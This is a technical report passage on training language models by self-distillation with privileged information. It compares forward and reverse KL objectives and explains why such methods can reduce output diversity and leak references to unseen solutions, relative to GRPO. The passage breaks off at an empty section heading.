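# Loss of diversity when a model is trained on its own better-informed predictions

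## How a model is trained on its own better-informed predictions

Self-distillation methods train a language model to match predictions made by the model itself or by a copy of it. In the form this report covers, the copy that makes the predictions is given the problem and extra material, most often a correct solution, while the copy being trained is given only the problem. Several groups published such methods within weeks of each other in early 2026. By August of that year, the literature had grown to more than two hundred works, according to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a critical review of the field.

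The methods raise accuracy efficiently, but they can make a model's answers less diverse. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on multiple-choice science questions, once by self-distillation and once by GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of answers per question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With one attempt per question, the self-distilled model answered 73.4% correctly and the GRPO model 71.9%. With sixteen attempts, where one correct attempt is enough, the self-distilled model reached only 78.5% and the GRPO model 83.6%. Both methods push the model only towards correct answers, so it is not obvious why self-distillation should leave it able to answer fewer questions in sixteen attempts.

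The difference at one attempt is smaller than the standard deviation between GRPO training runs (2.0 points), but the difference at sixteen attempts is much larger. On a second model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, both differences are large: 69.1% against 62.0% at one attempt, and 75.5% against 84.0% at sixteen. The experiment compares two trained models and does not show a rise and a fall within a single model, which is how Robert and Qader describe the Qwen figures. A model can score lower than it would have with GRPO without having lost anything it could do before training.

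### Teacher, student and privileged information

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a question $x$ and the tokens written so far, $y_{<t}$, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Sampling from these probabilities again and again produces a complete answer, called a rollout, and the probability of the whole rollout is the product of the steps:

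$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The probabilities at each step depend on the whole input, so adding to the input changes them even though the weights stay the same. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on a benchmark in which a model must pick the right call to a software tool. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the examples unaided and all of them with a demonstration (a full correct answer) in the prompt. The researchers also read fifty of the outputs produced with a demonstration and found the reasoning valid.

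Self-distillation uses that gap as a training signal. The model with the extra material is the teacher, and the model without it is the student. The extra material is called privileged information because the student never sees it, in training or afterwards. In ordinary distillation the teacher is a larger and more capable network, but here the teacher and student have the same or nearly the same weights, so the teacher's advantage comes entirely from its input.

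The idea is older than language models of this kind. In 2009, Vapnik and Vashist set out a theory of learning using privileged information. As Robert and Qader describe it, the extra information identifies which training examples are hard and never enters the final decision. Later work showed that distillation fits within the same framework. In 2022, two methods applied a similar idea to language models. STaR had a model write out reasoning for problems, kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, and trained the model on it. When the model could not solve a problem, STaR gave it the answer as a hint and had it write a justification, a step called rationalisation. Context distillation had a model write answers with helpful text in its prompt, then trained the same model to write those answers without the text. Both methods trained the model to reproduce finished text. In context distillation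 and in STaR's rationalised cases, the model had written that text with help it would not have later. In most of the 2026 methods, the student writes all the training text without help, both its wrong and right attempts are used for training, and the teacher provides its whole probability distribution at each token instead of one sampled token.

### One training step

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) develops the simplest version, On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), for competition mathematics. The training data are pairs of a problem $x$ and a reference solution $y^\star$.

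The student first receives only the problem, such as "find the derivative of $3x^2+2x-5$ at $x=2$", and samples a rollout $\hat y$, which the researchers cut off at 1,024 tokens. The method is on-policy because the student generates the training text, including any mistakes. A model that trains only on someone else's correct text gets no practice in continuing from its own errors, which it has to do at test time.

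Then the teacher scores the rollout. Its prompt contains the problem, the reference solution (differentiate to get $6x+2$, substitute, get 14) and an instruction to solve the problem by its own approach. The student's rollout follows this prompt, and a single pass through the network gives the probabilities the teacher would have assigned to every possible next token at each position, without the teacher writing anything. The same computation without the solution gives the student's probabilities. Robert and Qader calculate that, with Qwen3's vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, the teacher and student each produce a table of roughly 1,024 by 150,000 numbers.

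Suppose the student has written "$6x\,+$". With the solution in view the teacher puts nearly all its probability on "2". The student might put 0.7 there and scatter the rest. The training loss measures this gap at each position and averages over the rollout. Finally the optimiser changes the student's weights to shrink the gap, and treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed numbers. For the divergence that Zhao and colleagues use, and leaving clipping aside, the derivative with respect to the student's raw score for token $v$ is simply

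$$p_S(v) - p_T(v),$$

so every token that the teacher rates higher than the student does goes up, and every token that it rates lower goes down.

Connective words that mark a style of reasoning often showed far larger gaps than numbers and operators, and so dominated the signal. Zhao and colleagues therefore capped how much any single vocabulary entry could contribute. Without the cap, the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B fell during training.

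The contrast with GRPO explains much of the method's appeal. GRPO marks each rollout right or wrong with a reward $r_i$ and gives all its tokens the same credit, $r_i$ minus the group's average. If every rollout in the group is right, or every one is wrong, the credit is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Self-distillation gives each token a credit of its own. In the notation of Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, where $f$ is the privileged information, the credit for token $v$ at position $t$ is

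$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

It is positive where the extra information makes the token more likely and negative where it makes the token less likely. Whether the answer was correct affects this expression only through $f$.

### Forward and reverse KL

The usual measure of the gap between two probability distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. It is not symmetric, so there are two ways to apply it to a teacher $p_T$ and a student $p_S$:

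$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) = \sum_v p_T(v)\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}, \qquad \text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(p_S \,\|\, p_T) = \sum_v p_S(v)\log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}.$$

Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it is large when the student gives very low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so it is large when the student favors tokens that are very unlikely under the teacher, but it adds only a small penalty when the student drops one of the teacher's likely tokens.

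The choice between forward and reverse KL can change which of two students scores better. Suppose the teacher gives two good tokens a probability of 0.49 each and a bad token 0.02. A narrow student gives the same three tokens 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, while an indiscriminate student gives each a third. Under forward KL, the narrow student scores much worse (1.24 against 0.32, in natural logarithms, where lower is better). Under reverse KL, it scores slightly better (0.58 against 0.68), even though it gives one of the two equally good tokens a probability of only 0.02.

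The choice between forward and reverse KL does not by itself determine whether training narrows the student's outputs. OPSD applies forward KL one token at a time, along text that the student wrote. This protects the teacher's alternatives at the positions the student reaches, but it does not protect lines of reasoning that the student never starts. It also protects only alternatives to which the teacher still gives substantial probability, and there may be few of these when the teacher is given the solution.

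### The four founding methods

The four methods differ in the teacher's input, the source of the training text, the divergence used in the loss, and whether the teacher changes during training.

In OPSD the teacher sees a reference solution from a dataset, including its reasoning. Zhao and colleagues froze the teacher at the model's initial weights, which they found made training more stable. They chose forward KL after comparing it with reverse KL on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, using Qwen3-1.7B. The model's accuracy started at 36.7%. With forward KL it was 43.9% after 50 steps and 41.1% after 100. With reverse KL it was 37.5% after 50 steps and 35.0% after 100.

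In Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), the method of Hübotter and colleagues, the teacher's input can include feedback from the environment, such as the error message from a program that crashed, and a correct rollout that the student produced for the same question. When the only feedback is right or wrong, the teacher gets only the correct rollout. The science experiments of Nicolicioiu and colleagues also use correct rollouts this way, so their demonstrations come from the model's own successes. Hübotter and colleagues derive SDPO with reverse KL, but in practice they preferred the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with a mixture of the two, because training was more stable. The teacher's weights change during training, following either a running average of the student's weights or a blend of the current and initial weights.

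Shenfeld and colleagues designed Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT) so that a model could learn new skills from expert demonstrations without losing old ones. The teacher sees an expert's answer to the question, together with a request to respond in its own way, and its weights are a running average of the student's. Here too the practice differs from the theory, because the derivation uses reverse KL but they report that forward KL worked best.

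In π-Distill the teacher writes the text. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, had a particular obstacle in mind. The strongest commercial models show what they do, for instance which tools they call, but hide their reasoning, so a student cannot copy it. The privileged information is therefore a record of a stronger model's tool calls, with or without their arguments, or a hint that the model under training has drawn from such a record. The teacher uses it to attempt the task, and training improves both roles at once in a single set of weights:

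$$J = \alpha J_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\alpha) J_{\text{student}}.$$

The first term rewards the teacher for succeeding, while a KL penalty keeps it close to what the student would do. The second trains the student on the teacher's successful attempts, with a penalty on the same divergence. Training the teacher makes sense because, according to the paper, smaller models often cannot use privileged information well until they have learned how. The paper also tests a variant in which the student generates the attempts, with a reward for success and a reverse-KL penalty towards the teacher. This variant is also called OPSD in the paper, although it differs from the method of Zhao and colleagues in both the reward and the divergence.

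| Method | What the teacher sees | Who writes | Divergence | Teacher's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPSD, Zhao and colleagues | reference solution | student | forward KL, clipped | frozen at the start |
| SDPO, Hübotter and colleagues | student's own correct rollout, environment feedback | student | reverse KL in theory, Jensen–Shannon in practice | running average, or blend with the initial weights |
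| SDFT, Shenfeld and colleagues | expert demonstration | student | reverse KL in theory, forward KL in practice | running average |
| π-Distill, Penaloza and colleagues | a stronger model's actions, or hints from them | teacher | KL from teacher to student, plus a reward | shared with the student and trained jointly |

### The reported gains

On three mathematics competitions, OPSD raised Qwen3-1.7B's average score from 37.1% to 43.4% at its best checkpoint, while GRPO raised it to 37.7%. OPSD used one rollout of 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight of up to 16,000 tokens each. OPSD's advantage was smaller on the larger Qwen3-8B, for which Zhao and colleagues report 61.8% before training, 64.8% at OPSD's best checkpoint and 64.0% at GRPO's best. After the full hundred steps, OPSD scored 63.4%. The comparison somewhat favors OPSD, because more than half of GRPO's batches soon contained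 only groups with identical rewards, from which the model learned nothing.

SDPO averaged 70.2% on science questions and tool use, compared with 66.6% for a tuned version of GRPO, and its answers were up to eleven times shorter. On competitive programming problems, where the teacher saw error messages, it reached 48.8%, compared with 41.2%. Hübotter and colleagues obtained the science and tool-use result on Olmo as well as Qwen models, which is somewhat reassuring because Robert and Qader point to evidence that Qwen models can improve even under a random training signal. They also warn that AIME has only thirty questions, so each is worth more than three points, and that an OPSD step takes about twice as long as a GRPO step at an equal budget. The saving in tokens therefore does not translate directly into a saving in computation.

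Shenfeld and colleagues compared SDFT with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model directly on the expert's text. They taught a model facts about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. SDFT got 89% of the answers right in every detail, compared with 80% for supervised fine-tuning. On questions that depended only indirectly on the new facts, the scores were 98% and 80%. SDFT also did less damage to the model's older abilities. π-Distill outperformed the standard sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on tasks such as travel planning and retail customer service, even when the standard sequence had access to the stronger model's full reasoning.

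### Measuring what a model can still produce

Nearly all of these gains are averages over single attempts, so they don't show whether a model has several ways to reach a correct answer or only one. The usual remedy is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, its chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$, and pass@k is the average of this chance over the problems. With $k=1$, pass@k is ordinary accuracy.

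Suppose that before training, a model solves sixty of a hundred problems with probability 0.9 per attempt, thirty with probability 0.2, and the last ten never. Its pass@1 is 60%. With sixteen attempts, it is almost certain to solve each of the sixty and very likely to solve each of the thirty, so its pass@16 is about 89%. Now suppose that training raises the probability to 0.95 on seventy problems and lowers it to zero on the other thirty. Pass@1 rises to 66.5%, but pass@16 falls to 70%, because the model now reliably solves ten of the thirty difficult problems but can no longer solve the other twenty. With two attempts, both models solve about 70%, so an evaluation that allows only one or two attempts will show an improvement or almost no change.

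Nicolicioiu and colleagues measure functional diversity by the slope of the pass@k curve, which shows how many new problems further rollouts solve. The slope has to be read together with the curve's height, because a model that solves every problem on the first attempt also has a flat curve. Pass@k is also harder to interpret on multiple-choice questions, since random guessing among four options will hit the right one at least once in sixteen tries about 99% of the time. A high pass@16 on such questions, including the science results at the start of this section, may therefore reflect uncertainty about the answer as much as a variety of valid approaches.

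Semantic diversity is a more relevant measure. It counts the different strategies among the rollouts, regardless of wording, such as a geometric and an algebraic proof of the same theorem. Strategies are hard to count automatically, so Nicolicioiu and colleagues used an artificial task in which a model must find a path through a graph. Each route passes through nodes of one category, such as birds or fruits, and they measured diversity by counting the categories across 64 rollouts.

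Token entropy is the easiest of the measures to compute. At each position it is

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v),$$

which is zero when the model is certain of the next token and largest when all tokens are equally likely. It responds to a choice between two synonyms just as it does to a choice between two methods, and it can point in the wrong direction about diversity.

Self-distillation can improve pass@k. Shenfeld and colleagues checked whether SDFT had merely concentrated the model on answers it could already give, and found higher pass@k than the original model at every $k$ up to 128. This does not contradict the finding of Nicolicioiu and colleagues, who compared self-distillation with GRPO, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues compared it with the original model and with supervised fine-tuning. A self-distilled model can solve more problems than the original model at any number of attempts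 and still solve fewer in sixteen attempts than the original model would after reinforcement learning.

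## What the student converges to when it cannot see what the teacher saw

Even a student that reached the lowest possible training loss would not match its teacher. The teacher's predictions change with the solution in its prompt, but the student cannot see that solution, so it has only one distribution for each question. That distribution is a compromise between the teacher's predictions under different solutions. Its shape depends on the direction of the KL divergence, which solutions the teacher gets, and where the training text comes from. Some of these choices make it narrower than the model's distribution before training.

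### The imitation gap

Researchers who train robots and simulated agents met this problem earlier, because the expert that an agent copies is often a program with access to the full map. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain et al., 2020) illustrates the problem with a row of doors. In a version with four doors, the first gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a fixed code, which an agent could find by trial and error. The other three are unlocked. One of them gives a reward of 2 and the other two give −2 each, and the good door changes from one episode to the next. An expert that knows the good door opens it at once. A student that copies the expert without this knowledge learns to open one of the three unlocked doors at random, for an average reward of −2/3. It never learns the code, which would give it a reward of 1 every time, because the expert never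 enters it.

Weihs and colleagues call the difference between the two policies the imitation gap. They prove that a student trained with cross-entropy, which has the same minimum as forward KL, learns the average of the expert's behaviour over all the situations that look alike to the student. This average is wider than the expert's behaviour, since the expert opens one door and the student spreads its choices over three. The imitation gap therefore does not in itself narrow the student's behaviour, but it can remove actions that are useful only to an agent without the expert's information, such as using the code in this example.

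### Forward KL gives the average of the teachers

For a single question, let $c$ be the privileged information and $p(c)$ the frequency with which each version of it comes up. Let $\pi_0(y \mid c)$ be the teacher's probability for answer $y$ with $c$ in its prompt, and $\pi(y)$ the student's. The question itself is in every prompt, so the formulas leave it out. If the teacher writes the training text, the expected forward-KL loss is

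$$L = \sum_c p(c)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,\pi\big).$$

Now write $\bar\pi(y) = \sum_c p(c)\,\pi_0(y \mid c)$ for the average of the teachers. Multiplying and dividing by $\bar\pi(y)$ inside the logarithm splits the loss in two:

$$L = \underbrace{\sum_c p(c)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,\bar\pi\big)}_{I(Y;C)} + \mathrm{KL}\big(\bar\pi\,\|\,\pi\big).$$

Only the second term depends on the student, and it is zero exactly when $\pi = \bar\pi$, so the best student is the plain average. The first term is the mutual information between the answer and $c$, which measures how much knowing $c$ helps, on average, to predict the teacher's answer. Training cannot remove this term, because a student without access to $c$ cannot predict that part of the teacher's behaviour.

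The same quantity equals the entropy of the teachers' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. Since mutual information is never negative, the student is at least as spread out as its teachers are on average. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes this point for next-token predictions. The student can still be less spread out than the original model, because teachers that have a solution may all be far more certain than that model, and their average may then be more certain too.

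Whether it is depends on where $c$ comes from. Suppose that $c$ is one of the model's own answers, with no selection, and that the model is coherent, meaning that its predictions after reading $c$ are the ones that its joint predictions about $c$ and $y$ imply. By the law of total probability,

$$\sum_c \pi_0(c)\,\pi_0(y \mid c) = \pi_0(y).$$

The average of the teachers is then the original distribution, so forward KL leaves the model unchanged. A real language model need not be coherent in this sense, because nothing forces its predictions after reading a solution to average out to its predictions before reading one. The equation is still a useful baseline, since it shows that extra information alone does not narrow the model's distribution under forward KL.

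Selecting $c$ for correctness breaks the equality. For a coherent model, Bayes' rule gives the new average as

$$\bar\pi(y) = \pi_0(y)\,\frac{P(c \text{ correct} \mid y)}{P(c \text{ correct})}.$$

Each answer gains or loses probability according to how often it occurs with a correct demonstration. Wrong answers mostly lose probability, which is the purpose of the selection. Two correct answers keep their ratio only if correct demonstrations are equally likely alongside both. If the model often makes mistakes on the algebraic route to a theorem but rarely on the geometric one, a correct algebraic proof occurs with correct demonstrations less often, so it becomes less likely relative to the geometric proof even though both are right.

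### Reverse KL gives the geometric mean

Reverse KL puts the student's probabilities in front, so the averaging over $c$ falls on the logarithms of the teachers' probabilities:

$$\sum_c p(c)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid c)\big) = \sum_y \pi(y)\Big[\log \pi(y) - \sum_c p(c)\log \pi_0(y \mid c)\Big].$$

An average of logarithms is the logarithm of a geometric mean. With $g(y) = \prod_c \pi_0(y \mid c)^{p(c)}$ and $Z = \sum_y g(y)$, the loss becomes

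$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,g/Z\big) - \log Z,$$

so the best student is the geometric mean of the teachers, rescaled to sum to one. The part of the loss that remains is $-\log Z$, which in general differs from the mutual information. *Distill What You Trust* (2026) derives the same identity for several teachers that score one piece of student-written text.

The geometric mean is much stricter than the plain average because a product is small whenever one of its factors is small. Suppose two solutions are equally common, and a certain step has probability 0.5 for a teacher holding the first and 0.001 for a teacher holding the second. The plain average is about 0.25, while the geometric mean, before rescaling, is about 0.02. *AVSD* (2026), which studies teachers with different kinds of privileged information, describes the geometric mean as keeping what all the teachers support and the plain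 average as keeping what any of them supports. It also points out that the plain average's breadth is a drawback when a step favored by only one teacher makes sense only to someone who has read that teacher's prompt. Such a step cannot be told apart from a valid alternative route by its probabilities.

Reverse KL has a further disadvantage for steps that the student has nearly given up. *LEAF-OPD* (2026) derives the derivative of the loss with respect to the student's raw score for token $v$:

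$$p_S(v)\left[\log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)} - \mathrm{KL}(p_S\,\|\,p_T)\right].$$

The factor $p_S(v)$ shrinks the expression when the student gives the token little probability. If there are two possible tokens and the student gives one of them a probability of 0.001 where the teacher gives it 0.5, the upward push on that token is 0.499 under forward KL but only 0.007 under reverse KL. Training under reverse KL therefore raises the rare token's probability very slowly, even though the optimum may well include that token.

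### Demonstrations in the place of a reward

Nicolicioiu and colleagues rewrote the reverse-KL optimum so that one can compare it directly with reinforcement learning. They measure the effect of a correct demonstration on an answer by the pointwise conditional mutual information, or PCMI:

$$i(y; c) = \log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid c)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

This has the same form as SDPO's credit for a single token, but it applies to a whole answer. Let $\bar\imath(y) = \sum_c p(c)\,i(y;c)$ be the average PCMI over demonstrations. They also add a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the original model, which stands in for the fact that training usually stops before the student has moved very far. Substituting $\log\pi_0(y \mid c) = \log \pi_0(y) + i(y;c)$ into the loss gives

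$$(1+\beta)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) - \sum_y \pi(y)\,\bar\imath(y).$$

Reinforcement learning with a reward $R(y)$ and a KL penalty of strength $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ minimises an expression of the same form, with the reward in the place of $\bar\imath$. The solution has the same form as well. Each method multiplies the original probabilities by an exponential factor:

$$\pi^*_{\mathrm{SD}}(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{\bar\imath(y)}{1+\beta}\right), \qquad \pi^*_{\mathrm{RL}}(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}}\right).$$

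Take two correct answers, of which the original model produces $y_1$ $k$ times as often as $y_2$. A checker that marks answers right or wrong gives both the same reward, so the exponential factors cancel and the ratio after reinforcement learning is still $k$. After self-distillation it is

$$\frac{\pi^*_{\mathrm{SD}}(y_1)}{\pi^*_{\mathrm{SD}}(y_2)} = k\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\bar\imath(y_1) - \bar\imath(y_2)}{1+\beta}\right).$$

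The ratio stays at $k$ only if the demonstrations support both answers equally. It grows if they support the common answer more, which is likely when the model generates the demonstrations itself, because most of them then resemble the common answer.

The result concerns optimal policies. Nicolicioiu and colleagues acknowledge that all on-policy training, including GRPO, tends to concentrate on fewer answers for optimisation reasons, so the constant ratio under reinforcement learning describes the optimal policy and may not hold in a real training run. They claim that the optimal policy under self-distillation is itself narrower. They also assume that the teacher's weights are frozen, while the teacher in their experiments follows the student.

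For a coherent model the formula has a consequence that the paper does not draw. PCMI is symmetric, so $i(y;c)$ is also the log of how much more likely the demonstration becomes given the answer. If the demonstrations are unselected samples from the model, its average is

$$\bar\imath(y) = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(c)\,\|\,\pi_0(c \mid y)\big),$$

which is never positive and is most negative for answers that shift the model's expectations about other answers the most. An unusual solution usually shifts them more than a standard one. Reverse KL can therefore narrow the model with no selection for correctness at all, in exactly the case in which forward KL changes nothing.

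### Two routes to the same answer

An invented example shows the size of these effects. Before training, a model solves a problem by route A with probability 0.6 and by route B with probability 0.2, and makes an error with probability 0.2. The demonstrations are its own correct answers, so 75% follow route A and 25% follow route B. The teacher assigns probability 0.9 to the route in its prompt and 0.05 each to the other route and to an error.

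Under forward KL, the student's probability is $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.05 = 0.6875$ for route A and $0.75 \times 0.05 + 0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.2625$ for route B. Under reverse KL, the corresponding products are $0.9^{0.75} \times 0.05^{0.25} \approx 0.437$ and $0.05^{0.75} \times 0.9^{0.25} \approx 0.103$. The product for errors is 0.05, and dividing all three by their total, 0.590, gives the second-to-last row of the table. The last row is the limit of reinforcement learning with a very weak KL penalty.

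| | Route A | Route B | Errors | Ratio A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 3.00 |
| Forward KL, teacher-written text | 0.688 | 0.263 | 0.050 | 2.62 |
| Reverse KL | 0.741 | 0.175 | 0.085 | 4.24 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0 | 3.00 |

Accuracy rises in all three cases. Under reverse KL it rises from 80% to 91.5%, but route B becomes rarer than it was before training, even though it is correct and appears in a quarter of the demonstrations. The PCMI formula gives the same result. The average PCMI is $-0.317$ for route A and $-0.664$ for route B, a difference of 0.347, so the ratio of route A to route B becomes $3 \times e^{0.347} \approx 4.24$. With a penalty of $\beta = 1$, the ratio would be 3.57.

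The loss that remains under forward KL is the student's entropy, 0.758 nats (units of the natural logarithm), minus each teacher's, 0.394, or 0.364 nats. The original model's entropy was 0.950. The student's predictions are thus more spread out than its teachers' and less spread out than the original model's, but much of the drop from the original model comes from making fewer errors.

These numbers depend partly on the invented teacher. Under reverse KL the ratio is $18^{2a-1}$, where $a$ is the share of demonstrations that follow route A and 18 is 0.9 divided by 0.05. It exceeds the original 3 only if $a$ is above about 0.69. With evenly split demonstrations the two routes would become equally likely, though experiments with more varied demonstrations have not confirmed this prediction. The fall to 2.62 under forward KL is also partly an artefact, because this teacher gives the other route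 the same 0.05 as errors, whatever the original model preferred. A coherent alternative is a teacher that repeats the demonstration half of the time and otherwise draws a fresh answer from the original model. With the same correct demonstrations, forward KL then keeps the ratio at exactly 3 and reverse KL raises it to 4. If the demonstrations also include the errors, forward KL reproduces the original model and reverse KL raises the ratio to 3.78. The narrowing under reverse KL therefore does not depend on the particular numbers chosen for the teacher, but the slight widening under forward KL does.

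### Text that the student wrote

The result for forward KL depends on the teacher generating the training text. In most of the methods, the student generates it, so the guarantee fails. The following derivation is this report's own.

If the teacher wrote the first tokens $h$ of a text, they carry information about $c$, since a teacher tends to begin the solution it was shown. Among teacher-written texts that begin with $h$, the demonstration $c$ therefore appears with a frequency proportional to $p(c)\,\pi_0(h \mid c)$. The student that minimises forward KL averages the teacher's next-token probabilities over demonstrations, weighting each demonstration by this frequency. Multiplying these averaged probabilities across all the tokens of an answer $y$ gives $\bar\pi(y)$, the average of the teacher's probabilities for the complete answer.

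If the student wrote $h$, it did so without seeing $c$. The training procedure draws $c$ for the question, independently of what the student has written, so the weights stay at $p(c)$ all the way through the text:

$$\pi^*(v \mid h) = \sum_c p(c)\,\pi_0(v \mid h, c).$$

In the two-route example, if a teacher wrote a text that starts on route B, the probability that the teacher's prompt contained a route-B demonstration is 0.86. If the student wrote the text, the probability that the scoring teacher's prompt contains a route-B demonstration is 0.25, so three times out of four, a teacher with a route-A demonstration scores the next step on route B.

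This matters wherever such a teacher favors changing course. Suppose that each route has one later point at which the writer may abandon it, and that abandoned attempts count as errors. Suppose also that a teacher gives continuing a probability of 0.95 if it holds the same route and 0.5 if it holds the other. On teacher-written text, the student continues route B with probability 0.89, and the final ratio of A to B is 2.78. On student-written text, it continues with probability 0.61, and the ratio is 3.58, up from an initial 3. With two such points, the ratio is 2.88 on teacher-written text and 4.90 on student-written text. Forward KL on student-written text can therefore narrow the model more than reverse KL did in the table, and the effect grows with every point at which the routes could diverge.

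A corridor task from Weihs and colleagues shows the same effect. The goal is at one end of the corridor, and the expert always walks towards it, but the student sees only the cells nearby. A student that imitates the expert therefore steps left or right with equal probability until it can see one of the ends. Its own earlier moves don't reveal where the goal is, so the expert's advice still averages out to equal odds for left and right. If the expert had made those moves and the student could remember them, the first step would have revealed the right direction.

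The argument shows that forward KL does not prevent a loss of diversity on student-written text, but it does not show that the loss always occurs. If a teacher with a route-A solution continues a route-B text competently, route B loses no probability. The assumption that the privileged information $c$ is independent of $h$ also fails when $c$ is feedback on the student's own attempt, as it can be in SDPO. Nicolicioiu and colleagues expect such feedback to match the student's text better for this reason, but they leave it out of their analysis. They also note a related weakness of scoring one token at a time, which is that a student's text and a demonstration may resemble each other only as wholes, and a teacher scoring an early token cannot take into account the text that follows.

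### The leftover information and leakage

The loss that training cannot remove has become the basis of a stronger criticism. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, prove the forward-KL decomposition for next-token predictions and conclude that self-distillation with privileged information sets the student an ill-posed task. (They write the best student as an average over $c$ given the text so far, while the loss they analyse draws $c$ from the question alone. The two agree on teacher-written text and can differ on student-written text.)

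Their argument turns on what happens in a single training step. The step uses one solution $c$, so its gradient is

$$g(c) = g^* + \delta(c), \qquad \delta(c) = -\sum_v \big[p_T(v \mid c) - \bar p_T(v)\big]\,\nabla \log p_S(v),$$

where $g^*$ pulls the student towards the average teacher $\bar p_T$ and $\delta(c)$ pulls it towards this particular one. Averaged over all solutions, $\delta$ is zero. Early in training $g^*$ is large and the student improves. As the student approaches the average, $g^*$ shrinks and $\delta$ does not. According to Yang and colleagues, the accumulated pulls then lead the model to store guesses about the solution in its weights, as a way of predicting a teacher whose prompt it cannot see. They call the result privileged information leakage.

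When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that reads images as well as text, its accuracy on validation questions peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined. Over 100 steps, the model referred more and more often to a reference solution it could not see. In one answer it wrote that the reference solution used nine values, and later that the reference solution gave "No", which contradicted its own calculation. The divergence between teacher and student fell briefly and then stayed flat, whereas it fell steadily when the teacher was a separate model with no privileged information. Leakage was greatest when they matched only the teacher's most probable token and least when they matched only the student's.

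The flat divergence fits the theorem well, but the case that the leftover loss causes harm is weaker. Ordinary training on human text also has a loss that no model can remove, because people continue the same sentence in different ways and each example pulls the model towards one continuation. That noise averages out well enough for language models to learn, so something else has to explain why it would accumulate in a harmful direction here. One possible explanation is memorisation, which doesn't depend on noise. If the dataset contains one solution per question, a large enough network can lower its training loss by learning which solution belongs to which question, and this would be of little use on new questions. The training settings may also have contributed. Yang and colleagues followed the original implementations in using a learning rate ten times as high for self-distillation as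 for GRPO. They also updated the teacher every ten steps, while the theorem describes a fixed teacher.

The reported damage also varies. On Yang and colleagues' five benchmarks, the self-distilled model averaged 52.5%, one point above the untrained model and 1.4 points below GRPO. *CEPO* (2026), which accepts their explanation, reports that both OPSD and SDPO scored below the untrained model on four of five benchmarks. *DemoPSD* (2026) also accepts it and attributes leakage to imitating the privileged teacher at every token.

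Text-only models show leakage as well. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct three kinds of help with 725 competition problems. Unaided, the model solved 76.4% of them in at least one of eight attempts. With a full solution it solved 95.9%, with a plan 99.4%, and with a list of subproblems 99.2%. The students trained on these three teachers scored 56%, 56% and 63% on AIME 2025, where the original model had scored 66%. The test has only thirty questions, so the largest drop is about three questions and the decline is suggestive at best. But the teachers' large advantage clearly did not carry over. The leakage appeared in phrases such as "the given solution", which some students wrote when their prompt contained only the question.

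Du and colleagues looked for the source of such phrases in the teacher's scores. About 3% of tokens accounted for more than half of the disagreement between teacher and student. In a separate test, they gave the teacher a graph of the solution's steps. They then picked positions where teacher and student strongly disagreed and, at each one, let the teacher continue the text up to a total of sixteen tokens. They counted 507 explicit references to the hidden graph and 64 recognisable attempts at correction.

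These phrases need a different explanation from the one Yang and colleagues give. A teacher tends to mention "the given solution" regardless of which solution it was given, because every version of its prompt contains one. If all the teachers give the phrase the same probability, the mutual information between the phrase and $c$ is zero, so the phrase contributes nothing to $\delta$. The student learns it anyway, since both the plain average and the geometric mean keep what all the teachers have in common. Such phrases therefore show that the student has learned to write like a model that was given a solution, but they aren't evidence that it has stored guesses about particular solutions.

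The phrases may also matter less for accuracy than they seem to. Penaloza and colleagues saw very high divergence on a few tokens that refer to the privileged information, such as "hint", but penalizing the model for how often it used them made little difference to final performance.

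## How sampled correct answers favour solutions that are already common

In the two-route example, 75% of the demonstrations followed route A because 75% of the model's correct answers did, and that share stayed fixed. In SDPO, the share changes during training because the student generates new rollouts at every step, and the correct ones serve as demonstrations for that step. If training makes route A more common, more of the demonstrations given to the teacher follow route A, which increases its share again.

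### The feedback loop

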